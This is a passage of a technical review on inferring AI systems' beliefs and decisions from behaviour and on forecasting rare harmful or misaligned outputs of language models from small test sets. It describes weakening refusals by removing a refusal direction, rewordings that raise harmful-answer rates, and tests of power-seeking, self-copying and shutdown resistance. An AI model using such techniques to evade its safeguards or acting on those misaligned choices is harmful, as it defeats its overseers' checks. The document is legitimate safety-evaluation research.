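| 10,001 | 90% | 0.7 points | 0.05 points |
| 10,001 | 10% | 2.0 points | 0.14 points |

An agent that can handle very long goals must have an accurate model, even if it does badly compared with the best possible agent. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. With goals of 101 steps, the maximum error for an event with a 0.1% probability is nearly five times that probability.

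Richens and colleagues also proved that this method reveals nothing about an agent that only has to be good at achieving immediate results. Such an agent may know which of two actions is more likely to succeed without having learned either one's probability of success. The triage system makes one decision per patient and doesn't take goals as input, so the method wouldn't work for it. The method is better suited to agents that follow instructions over many steps.

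The theorem's assumption is strict, because a single goal that the agent never achieves makes δ = 1 and the error bound useless. Richens and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice by training agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent violated the assumption by failing completely at some goals. Agents with more training data still handled longer goals well on average, and the average error in the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Here n is the longest goal length at which the agent's average success rate was within 4% of the best possible.

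The result is encouraging, but it comes from one small artificial environment. A low average error can also hide large errors in the recovered probabilities for particular actions, and those actions could be the ones that matter in a new situation.

The recovered model describes the real environment, which may differ from what the system believes. To recover the system's beliefs, an observer must instead assume that the system achieves its goals well *according to its own world model*. Richens and colleagues show that the same method then recovers that model, with the same error bound.

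The method recovers how likely each result is after each action. Even a perfect recovery wouldn't distinguish the two world models in the medical example, because they agree on these probabilities for both treatments. They disagree about what would happen if a drug raised everyone's blood pressure. If giving that drug were one of the system's possible actions, the observer could ask about it in the same way. Otherwise, the drug would be a change to the environment, and Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to a new environment takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

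### Access to the policy

None of these methods requires access to a system's internal workings, so in principle they could work for models whose developers keep those workings secret. But the methods require different kinds of access to the system's behaviour.

| Method | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| Bounds by Bellot and colleagues | Exact probabilities of the outcomes of every decision in the training environment, including their utility |
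| Tests by Yamin and colleagues | The system's stated beliefs and decisions on a sample of cases, and the true answers |
| Recovery by Richens and colleagues | The system's exact response to any goal, after any sequence of events |

A clinic with an ordinary record of decisions has none of these. It could obtain the second by running tests, but the other two require exact probabilities or unlimited queries. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent always responds the same way to the same situation and goal, so one query is enough to learn its response. If a language model samples its actions at random, the observer has to repeat each query to learn which action is more likely. The observer needs the most repetitions near the switching point, where the model may choose the two goals almost equally often.

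## Computing those bounds from a finite sample

Bellot and colleagues build their bounds from probabilities such as the share of patients given treatment B who had high blood pressure and recovered. They treat these probabilities as exact. An observer who estimates them from a record also has sampling error, on top of the uncertainty about the preference gap that would remain even if the probabilities were exact. A larger record reduces only the sampling error.

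### Two sources of width

In the medical example, when the probabilities are known exactly, the preference gap for B over A lies between −0.4 and +0.8. The range is 1.2 wide because nobody has seen how the 60% of patients with normal blood pressure would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were high.

Estimation error widens the range further. With data on 100 patients per treatment, one-sided 95% limits extend it to about −0.50 to +0.87. With 10,000 patients per treatment, the range is −0.41 to +0.81, only about a tenth narrower.

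For some questions, the remaining width of the bounds does not depend on the data. Bellot and colleagues also ask whether a system believes its own decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. They prove that the range of possible differences in outcome is always exactly 1 wide. If 60% of a group recovers, the difference could be anything from −0.6 to +0.4. A larger record would give a more precise estimate of the 60% but would not narrow the range.

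### What the interval should contain

An ordinary confidence interval is designed to contain the true value. When the data identify only a range of possible values, an interval could instead be designed to contain the whole range. Imbens and Manski (2004) showed in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that these two goals lead to different intervals.

Suppose again that weekend children will make up exactly 30% of the clinic's patients, and that the system referred 8.7% of the 1,000 patients on record. The estimated range for the overall referral rate is then 6.1% to 36.1%.

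| What the interval should contain, with 95% confidence | Standard errors added at each end | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| The whole range | 1.96 | 4.9% to 37.3% |
| The true referral rate | 1.645 | 5.1% to 37.1% |

The second interval is narrower because the true rate can't be near both ends of the range at once. If the system refers no weekend children, the true rate is at the lower end, 30 points below the upper end. The interval then misses the true rate only if its lower limit is too high, so the clinic can allow a 5% chance of that error instead of 2.5%. The same reasoning applies at the upper end.

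This breaks down when the range is very narrow. If almost no future patients were weekend children, the true rate would be close to both ends, and an interval with 1.645 standard errors on each side would contain it only about 90% of the time. It would also be shorter than the usual interval for a rate that the data fully identify, which makes no sense. Imbens and Manski therefore replace 1.645 with a number C that solves

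Φ(C + w) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and w is the width of the range in standard errors. C is 1.96 when the range has no width, 1.77 when it is half a standard error wide, and 1.68 when it is one standard error wide. It is already close to 1.645 at two standard errors.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, noticed that their most general result relies on a hidden condition. The estimate of the range's width must become unusually accurate as the true width approaches zero. The clinic example meets this condition, because a sample gives a very precise estimate of the share of missing patients when hardly any are missing. The condition can fail when the two ends of the range are estimated from different samples. Stoye also analyses the problem without it.

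### How many decisions it takes to rule one out

To rule out treatment A, an observer needs only the lower end of the range for B over A, so a one-sided limit is enough. In the medical example that lower end is

P_B(high, recovered) + P_A(high, not recovered) − 1,

where P_B describes patients given B and P_A describes patients given A.

The original numbers give a lower bound of −0.4 on the preference gap, which doesn't rule out A. Suppose instead that 80% of training patients had high blood pressure, and that B cured three quarters of them while A cured three eighths. The first probability is 0.6 and the second is 0.5, so the gap is at least 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1. An observer who knew these probabilities exactly could conclude that the system won't choose A.

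Now suppose the system took A at random 1% of the time while it was exploring, and B the rest of the time. If n is the number of patients who received A, then 99n received B, and the standard error of the estimated bound is

√(0.25/n + 0.24/(99n)) ≈ 0.502/√n.

The bound of 0.1 must be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero, so n must be at least 69 and the record must contain about 6,900 decisions. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the few patients given A. If the system had tried both treatments equally often, 266 decisions would have been enough.

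Even 6,900 decisions would often be too few. The calculation assumes that the estimate is exactly 0.1, but it will be lower about half the time, and the observer then can't rule out A. For an 80% chance of ruling out A, the observer needs 157 patients given A, which takes about 15,700 decisions.

If the system never takes A, no number of decisions is enough. The second probability could then be zero, so the lower bound is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, even if the observer knows everything about B. The bound couldn't rise above zero even if B cured every patient, because A might have cured them all too.

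A program that fills empty cells automatically can hide this. Suppose it adds one imaginary patient to each of the four combinations of blood pressure and recovery. If no real patients were given A, it would estimate P_A(high, not recovered) at 25%. If 80% of the patients given B had high blood pressure and recovered, the estimated lower bound would be 0.8 + 0.25 − 1 = +0.05, and the program would rule out A without data from any patient who received it.

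### Picking the best of several bounds

When an observer has several lower bounds, the theorem for systems grounded in several environments uses the highest one. This is correct when the probabilities are exact. When they are estimated, the highest bound is often the one that sampling error has raised the most.

Suppose ten experiments each imply a true lower bound of −0.05, so none of them rules out A, and the ten estimates are independent, each with a standard error of 0.05. The highest estimate will be about +0.03 on average. Ordinary 95% limits don't solve this problem, for the same reason that separate intervals weren't enough for claims about all nine of the clinic's cells.

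In *Intersection Bounds*, Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen (2009) studied this problem in economics, where researchers often combine many bounds by taking the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. They warn that using estimates in place of the true bounds can cause severe bias and routinely makes the range look too narrow. They developed confidence intervals for such bounds and an estimator that corrects the bias at the median. The Bonferroni correction is a cruder remedy. With ten bounds, the observer would compute a 99.5% lower limit for each, 2.58 standard errors below the estimate instead of 1.645, and then take the highest.

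The number of comparisons grows quickly. Ten environments give 100 pairs, since the figures for B and A can come from different environments. When the system has more than two options, several alternatives might also rule out the same decision.

### When the system's beliefs are slightly wrong

Bellot and colleagues relax the grounding assumption with *approximate grounding*, which allows the system's beliefs to differ from the true probabilities by up to a distance δ. The observer then has to find the lowest preference gap across all sets of beliefs within that distance.

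One measure of distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the distance is 0.1 and the true recovery rate with B is 60%, the system may believe the rate is anywhere from 50% to 70%.

Bellot and colleagues estimated the effect of a total variation of 0.1 by random search. They drew possible beliefs from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the true probabilities, discarded those more than 0.1 away, and kept the lowest preference gap among the rest. The exact minimum for B over A is easy to find by hand. The system could believe that P_B(high, recovered) is 0.3 instead of 0.4 and that P_A(high, not recovered) is 0.1 instead of 0.2, which gives 0.3 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.6.

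| Lower bound on the preference gap | Exact grounding | Random search | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.4 | −0.55 | −0.6 |
| A over B | −0.8 | −0.88 | −0.9 |

The search missed both minima because they lie at the edge of the allowed region. The minimum for B over A requires the beliefs about both treatments to be wrong by the full 0.1 in the least favourable direction, and random draws rarely come close to that. The error is always optimistic, since no beliefs in the region can have a gap below the true minimum. The differences are small here, but random search becomes less reliable as the number of probabilities grows. A Dirichlet distribution centred on a probability of zero also keeps that probability at zero, so the search would leave out systems that give some probability to an outcome that never occurs.

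In the example where the bound was 0.1, a total variation of 0.1 would lower it to −0.1, so the observer could no longer rule out A. Ruling out A would require the system's beliefs to be within 0.05 of the truth for each treatment.

Approximate grounding concerns errors in the system's beliefs. The observer's estimates also have errors, and a longer record reduces only the errors in the estimates. If the system's beliefs are within δ of the true probabilities and the observer's estimates are within ε of those probabilities, the beliefs could be as far as δ + ε from the estimates. The observer should therefore search all beliefs within that distance.

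An inequality that Tsachy Weissman and colleagues proved in 2003 shows how much data a given ε requires. For n independent observations with k possible outcomes, the chance that the observed frequencies differ from the true distribution by a total variation of ε or more is at most

(2^k − 2) · e^(−2nε²).

The medical example has four outcomes, since blood pressure is high or normal and the patient recovers or doesn't. For ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, the inequality requires

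n ≥ ln(14/0.05) / (2 · 0.1²) ≈ 282

observations of each decision. If the system takes A 1% of the time, that means about 28,200 decisions.

The system may have the same difficulty. If it tried A only a few dozen times in training, its beliefs about A could easily be wrong by 0.1, even if it learned as well as possible from those trials. If its beliefs match the frequencies in its training log, an observer with the full log can use those frequencies directly as estimates of the beliefs, whether or not they match the true probabilities.

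### A general procedure

These pieces fit into one procedure that works for any of the bounds:

1. List every probability that the bound depends on, for each decision and each environment.
2. Use the record to construct a region that contains all these probabilities at once with 95% confidence. The Bonferroni correction and Weissman's inequality are two ways to do this.
3. Leave the probabilities unrestricted for any decision that has no observations.
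4. If the system's beliefs may be wrong by up to δ, extend the region by δ.
5. Find the lowest value of the bound anywhere in the region, by exact optimisation where possible.
6. Rule out the decision only if this value is above zero, or above λ for a system that overlooks small differences in utility.

If the record consists of independent draws, the region contains the true probabilities at least 95% of the time. When it does, the lowest value the bound takes in the region is no higher than the true bound, so the observer won't wrongly treat a decision as excluded. The observer can also compare any number of bounds and pick the best, because they all come from the same region.

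This protection requires more data. In the example with a true bound of 0.1, the observer could use either exact binomial limits for the two probabilities, with a 2.5% chance of error for each, or Weissman's inequality for the full set of outcomes. The table assumes that the system's beliefs are exactly right and that the estimates equal the true values.

| Method | Patients given A | Total decisions if the system takes A 1% of the time |
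|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation for the bound | 69 | 6,900 |
| Exact limits for the two probabilities | about 124 | 12,400 |
| Weissman's inequality for all four outcomes | 384 | 38,400 |

Weissman's inequality needs the most data because it covers every event the four outcomes can form, while this bound uses only one per treatment. The inequality is more useful when the observer doesn't yet know which bounds they will compute.

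Step 3 applies only when nobody received A. If some patients did but none of them had a particular outcome, the rule of three still gives an upper bound on that outcome's probability.

Rare contexts need special care because the general formula divides by the share of patients in the context. Suppose an observer has 1,000 patients for each treatment and wants to know what the system would do for patients with a rare symptom, which high blood pressure can cause. In each group, 21 patients had the symptom, 20 with high blood pressure and one with normal blood pressure. Of the 20, B cured 18 and A cured 12. With these rates, the formula gives a lower bound of +0.24 for B over A, which would rule out A if the rates were exact. But the estimate depends on only 20 of the 1,000 patients per treatment, so with separate 95% intervals for each count, the bound could be as low as about −0.43, and a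 simultaneous region would allow even lower values.

### Bayesian computation

Simple formulas like the one for the medical example aren't always available. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim, 2021) presents a method for any set of discrete variables whose causal diagram is known. A causal diagram shows which variables can directly affect which others, and where hidden factors may affect them.

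Zhang and colleagues proved that a finite number of types is always enough to cover every model, even though hidden factors could take infinitely many values. In the medical example, a patient's blood pressure is usually high or normal, and the patient either recovers or doesn't under each of the four combinations of treatment and blood pressure. This makes 2 × 2⁴ = 32 types. Any world model for this example, however complicated, has the same consequences as some mixture of these 32 types.

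An observer who knows the exact probabilities can find the lowest and highest preference gap among all the mixtures that match the data. This search can take exponentially long for more complicated diagrams. For finite samples, Zhang and colleagues start with a prior over the frequencies of the types and use *Gibbs sampling* to draw from the posterior. The computer samples a type for each patient using the current frequencies, then draws new frequencies based on those types, and repeats this many times. Each draw of the frequencies gives one value for the quantity of interest. A *credible interval* is a range that contains a given share of the posterior probability.

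They tested the method on several artificial problems and on data from a large trial of stroke treatments. In the stroke problem, they wanted the average health score, from 0 to 3, if every patient received aspirin without heparin. The full trial gives the answer, 1.34. They discarded patients by a rule that depended partly on age and then hid the ages, so that the remaining 1,000 resembled ordinary records in which an unrecorded factor influenced treatment. The last two rows show the comparison with Manski's worst-case bounds.

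| Problem, with 1,000 observations | True value | Credible interval | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a treatment works and is necessary | 0.19 | 0 to 0.68 | Best possible range: the same |
| Effect of a treatment in a diagram with two hidden factors | 0.40 | close to 0.20 to 0.63 | Best possible range: 0.20 to 0.63 |
| Health score with aspirin alone | 1.34 | 0.44 to 2.32 | 0.31 to 2.87 |
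| Effect of a treatment in another such diagram | 0.59 | 0.49 to 0.65 | 0.22 to 0.83 |

In two other problems, the data and diagram identified a single value, and the draws clustered around it. The first two rows of the table are the strongest evidence that the method finds the right range, because a formula gave the best possible range to compare against. The last row had no such formula, so its narrow interval could reflect information in the diagram or the influence of the prior.

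As with a context that was never observed, the data can't correct the prior within the range. Suppose an observer knows every training probability in the original medical example exactly. Let u be the share of patients with normal blood pressure who would recover with B if their blood pressure were high, and let v be the corresponding share for A. The preference gap is then 0.2 + 0.6(u − v), and the data say nothing about u or v. Two priors might both seem neutral:

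| Prior | 95% credible interval for the gap | Probability that the system prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| All values of u and v equally likely | −0.27 to +0.67 | 78% |
| All mixtures of the 32 types equally likely | about −0.01 to +0.41 | about 97% |

The second prior gives a narrower interval because u and v are each sums of the frequencies of many types, and the differences tend to average out. An observer who used this prior would be almost certain that the system prefers B, although the data are consistent with any gap from −0.4 to +0.8.

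Zhang and colleagues avoid much of this problem by reporting 100% credible intervals, which include every value the posterior allows. They note that these intervals approach the best possible range as the sample grows, provided that the prior doesn't exclude any values. But they can compute the intervals only from a finite number of draws. They used at least 4,000, enough to be 95% confident that the computed interval lies between the true 95% and 100% credible intervals. With the second prior, 4,000 draws would typically span only about −0.2 to +0.6, because the draws seldom reach the extremes, as in the random search for the lowest preference gap.

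### Estimators for records with many variables

Listing types is impractical when a record includes exact ages, laboratory results and dozens of other details. *Towards Estimating Bounds on the Effect of Policies under Unobserved Confounding* (Bellot and Chiappa, 2024) develops estimators for such records. These estimators bound the average outcome under a new policy when hidden factors may have affected both the old decisions and their outcomes. *Nonparametric Bounds for Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Treatment Rules* (2025) addresses the same problem for medical treatment rules.

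The simplest bound is easy to interpret. Suppose a clinic's new rule would make the same decision as the old one for 70% of patients, and that those in this group who recovered make up 50% of all patients. Nobody knows how the other 30% would do under the new rule, so the new rule's recovery rate must be between 50% and 80%. For a policy that chooses at random, the width of this range is the average probability that its decision would differ from the one on record.

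A causal diagram can narrow the range. If hidden factors affected some of the decisions but not others, the observer can reweight the data to remove the uncertainty about the unaffected ones. The diagram may also contain an *instrument*, a variable that influences the decision but affects the outcome only through it, such as which doctor happened to be on duty. Each doctor's patients give a separate lower and upper bound, and Bellot and Chiappa take the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound. Their estimator chooses among estimated bounds, which creates the bias that Chernozhukov and colleagues described.

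Each bound can be estimated with a form of inverse propensity weighting or with a regression model that predicts the outcomes. Bellot and Chiappa combine the two using *double machine learning*, which uses the weighted outcomes to correct the regression's predictions. The error in the estimated bound then depends mainly on the product of the errors in the weighting and regression models. With 10,000 cases, two models with errors of around 0.1 can give a bound with an error of around 0.01. If one of the models is exactly right, the estimate of each separate bound is unbiased even if the other model is wrong.

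The researchers tested the estimators on four artificial problems, including one with 100 background variables. All of them approached the true bounds when both models were good. When the researchers replaced one model's output with random numbers, the combined estimator still worked. It also generally did best when they added errors that shrank slowly as the sample grew. In small samples, the weighting method was sometimes unstable because it divides by probabilities that may be close to zero.

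These tests measured how accurately the estimators found the ends of the range, but Bellot and Chiappa point out that accurate bounds can still be too wide to be useful. They also applied the method to survey data on obesity from Colombia, Peru and Mexico, asking how average body mass index would change if a health campaign led more people to exercise regularly and rarely eat high-calorie food. Body mass index ran from 12 to 50 in the data. Campaigns with larger effects on behaviour appeared to reduce obesity, but the ranges remained wide.

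In the diagram, hidden factors may affect both diet and weight, and only 12% of people in the data rarely ate high-calorie food. If a campaign raised that share to 80% and diet had just two categories, the new policy would disagree with the recorded diet about 73% of the time. Without an instrument, that disagreement alone would leave a range of roughly 28 points of body mass index, however large the survey was.

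The estimators also assume positivity. In their experiments, Bellot and Chiappa enforced it by raising any estimated probability below 1% to 1%. This is fairly safe for the weighting method, because smaller weights on rare cases make the range wider. The regression method is riskier because it extrapolates. If nobody in some group received a treatment, the model still predicts an outcome for them, and the combined estimator has no recorded outcomes to correct that prediction. The range is then narrower than the data justify.

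## Forecasting rare behaviour of language models from small test sets

A company about to release a language model can run its own tests, so it isn't limited to a record of past decisions. But the tests are tiny compared with the model's later use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use answer billions a day. If 1,000 independent test queries produce no harmful answers, then by the rule of three, the harmful rate could still be up to 0.3%, or three million harmful answers per billion queries. The test would almost certainly miss a rate of one in a million, which would still produce about a thousand harmful answers per billion queries.

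### From yes or no to a probability

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from a distribution it computes. The same query can therefore get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. A test with one answer per query records only whether that answer showed the behaviour being tested. Jones and colleagues instead use each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour. If the query is the context c, this is the sum of π(d | c) over all answers d that show the behaviour.

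Many queries that look safe have a small but positive elicitation probability. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around their safety training. For each request, they compared a single answer, generated by always choosing the most likely token, with 10,000 randomly sampled answers.

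| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes can greatly affect the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 63% of requests that produced only harmless answers would seem to have at least one harmful answer. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make errors.

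### Extrapolating from ten queries

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability of any query. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. The *aggregate risk* is the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once. Aggregate risk can be high even when each query is very unlikely to produce the behaviour. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour is 63%.

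All three depend on the highest elicitation probabilities, most of which belong to queries that the company hasn't tested. The forecast works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of test queries and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p).
3. Take the ten highest scores, and pair each with the logarithm of the share of test queries that score at least as high.
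4. Fit a straight line to these ten points by least squares.
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n would exceed, and convert that score back into a probability.

With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.01% has a score of −2.22, 1% has a score of −1.53 and 50% has a score of 0.37. Scores can take any value, so any point on the extended line converts back to a probability between 0 and 1.

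The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, which studies the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest of many independent values approaches one of three shapes, including the *Gumbel distribution*. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. If the largest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

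where a is negative. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the forecast for the highest score among n queries:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

(The formula in the paper subtracts b instead of adding it, which doesn't follow from the equation for the line.)

Suppose a company tests 1,000 queries. The highest elicitation probability, p, is 0.1%, and one query in 100 has a probability of at least 0.01%. On a line through these two points, −log p falls by a quarter each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

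| Number of queries | −log p for the worst query | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5.4% |

With 100,000 queries, the worst one would have an elicitation probability of about 2.1%, so someone who sent it 50 times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

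The forecast is sensitive to which queries the company happens to draw. If the highest probability in the test had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the line through the same two ranks would give 5.9% for 100,000 queries, nearly three times the original forecast. Using ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

The line is a parametric assumption, like the additive formula for the clinic's referral rates, and we can't tell from the test queries whether it continues beyond them. Jones and colleagues support it with an analogy to training. A language model's errors shrink in a regular way as it trains for longer, and searching for the worst of a larger number of queries is, like training, a kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but the case for it depends on how accurate its forecasts are.

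### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested requests for information about 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful but not to refuse wrote 100,000 queries. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, and the base models behind them.

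Sampling thousands of answers to every query would have taken a lot of compute, so for most of the experiments the researchers used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it was to write one particular sentence about the substance, or an important word in that sentence.

They also tested whether a model would choose to seek power, preserve itself, or copy itself or important information elsewhere. The queries were 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a general model into, say, a sales or medical assistant. With each system prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions that offered one misaligned and one acceptable action. There were 41 questions about power-seeking and 33 about each of the other two behaviours. One question asked whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown.

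The table compares the method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a *log-normal* fit, which uses a bell curve for all the scores. The errors are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted into factors, so an error of 10 means that a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances, worst query | 47 | 235 |
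| Dangerous substances, behaviour frequency | 6 | 4,500 |
| Dangerous substances, aggregate risk (1,000 test queries) | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions, worst system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned actions, behaviour frequency | 11 | 12,500 |

For the worst query about dangerous substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error in the table describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. For deployments of 10,000 queries, increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the typical error from a factor of about 140 to about 19.

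The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low may lead a company to release an unsafe model. The line underestimated the value for the worst query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. The log-normal fit depends mostly on ordinary queries, so it can describe most of the data well and still be badly wrong about the most dangerous queries.

The errors for the worst system prompt are small partly because the probabilities are larger. A forecast of 60% when the truth is 70% is wrong by a factor of only 1.2. In the harder cases, where no test prompt gave the misaligned action a probability above 50%, the typical error was a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the log-normal fit. When the researchers averaged the model's choices over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. These results combine all three types of action, so they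 don't show how well the method forecasts power-seeking alone. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it would do when acting freely.

A smaller experiment came closer to real use. The researchers repeatedly sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained an important word about the substance. For deployments of up to 10,000 queries, forecasts for the worst query were typically off by a factor of about 1.5. When the worst query crossed 50% in deployment but not in the test, the forecast gave a warning 75% of the time. This figure doesn't count false alarms.

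The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as their tests. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by a factor of a million. On a logarithmic plot, that is twice the longest distance Jones and colleagues tested, though they consider it only slightly more extrapolation. When they used the method to decide which of two models should search for dangerous queries, they also found that its forecasts tended to be too high, especially the longer ones.

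### Outputs too rare to sample

The method needs a positive elicitation probability for each of the ten highest-scoring queries, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Repeated sampling often gives an estimate of zero. If a query has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 sampled answers will all be harmless.

*Importance sampling* draws cases from a distribution in which the behaviour is more common and gives each case less weight to compensate. If f(x) is the normal probability of case x and g(x) is its probability in the test, each case that shows the behaviour counts as f(x)/g(x) of a case.

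Suppose a model fails on only one kind of request, which makes up one in a million real requests. If an evaluator makes one in ten test requests of that kind, they must count each failure as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 100 out of 1,000 tests fail, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.00001/1,000, or one in a million. Like inverse propensity weighting, this method leaves out anything that the test distribution never produces.

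Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on very small language models of one, two or four layers. They used each method to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most likely next token when the input was a random string of tokens. Each input always gave the same output, so all the randomness came from the inputs. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. The rarest tokens would be the output only about four times in that many runs, so their measured probabilities are still rough.

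The two importance-sampling methods change the input distribution to favour tokens that make the target output more likely. The method that adjusts each input position separately worked better on the smaller models, while the one that accounts for how tokens interact worked better on the larger models.

Wu and Hilton also tried methods that don't need to find an input that produces the rare output. The better one splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,000 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, and the share that would produce the output is the estimate of its probability. The method assumes the two parts are independent. It did better than plain random sampling but worse than importance sampling.

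Importance sampling can still fail when examples are hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the case of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but it is easy to estimate how often that code would appear by treating the codes as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had dealt with zeros by adjusting all the estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu instead reach the rare event in stages. For example, they can split a probability of one in a million into six stages, each with a probability of one in ten. At each stage, their method keeps the patterns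 of internal activity that come closest to producing the output and generates new ones near them.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A company looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias, though perhaps not if it has to investigate every alarm.

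Researchers have also applied importance sampling to tests on which models almost never fail. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method for finding the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong and sampling them more often. For models with error rates between 0.1% and 0.01%, its estimates had standard errors of about 1% of the estimated rate. Plain random sampling would need 10 million to 100 million questions to be that precise.

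### An unsafe copy of the model

Wu and Hilton varied the input, but a query's elicitation probability depends on the many answers the model could give to that one query. Angell and colleagues estimate this probability by sampling from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often.

To make the copy, they record the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and take the difference between the two averages. Partly removing this difference as the model runs makes it refuse less often. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. If the original is 10,000 times less likely to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer.

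If the copy differs too much from the original, it would produce many answers that the original would almost never produce, and a few answers with large weights could dominate the estimate. To reduce this problem, Angell and colleagues either mix the two models' token probabilities or use the copy to generate the first part of an answer and the original to generate the rest. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

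On the 313 harmful requests, 1,000 samples per request from the copy generally gave estimates similar to those from 10,000 samples from the original. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with plain sampling, including in tests of flattery and made-up facts. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples.

The method also gives much smaller estimates, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4. The comparison doesn't show how accurate these are, because it left out every request for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no harmful answers. Ordinary sampling also can't check a value as small as 5 in a trillion.

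Making the copy also requires access to the model's internal workings. A good copy may be hard to make for other behaviours too. *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding likely transcripts that show a rare behaviour, reports that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which samples from the original model until it has examples of the behaviour and then trains a copy on them. This takes many samples when the behaviour is very rare.

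Angell and colleagues then asked another model, Grok-3, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without changing their meaning. Rewording often changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Two contexts that look almost identical to a person can therefore have very different decision probabilities, so it is risky to assume smoothness if the distance between queries is based on their meaning.

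They also used their estimates to forecast the worst-query risk on queries they had held back. They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 reworded requests to a test set and the other 70% to a simulated deployment. If a share F of the test queries had elicitation probabilities of at most τ, the forecast chance that at least one of n new queries would exceed τ is

1 − Fⁿ.

For example, if 1% of test queries exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new queries exceeds it is 63%. The forecasts closely matched the results, but this was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula uses the observed shares and does not extrapolate, so it gives a chance of zero for any threshold above the highest probability in the test. The random split also put rewordings of nearly every request in both sets. The results therefore show that the method can forecast behaviour on new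 wordings of familiar requests, but not that it works for new kinds of request.

### Whether test queries resemble real ones

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it.

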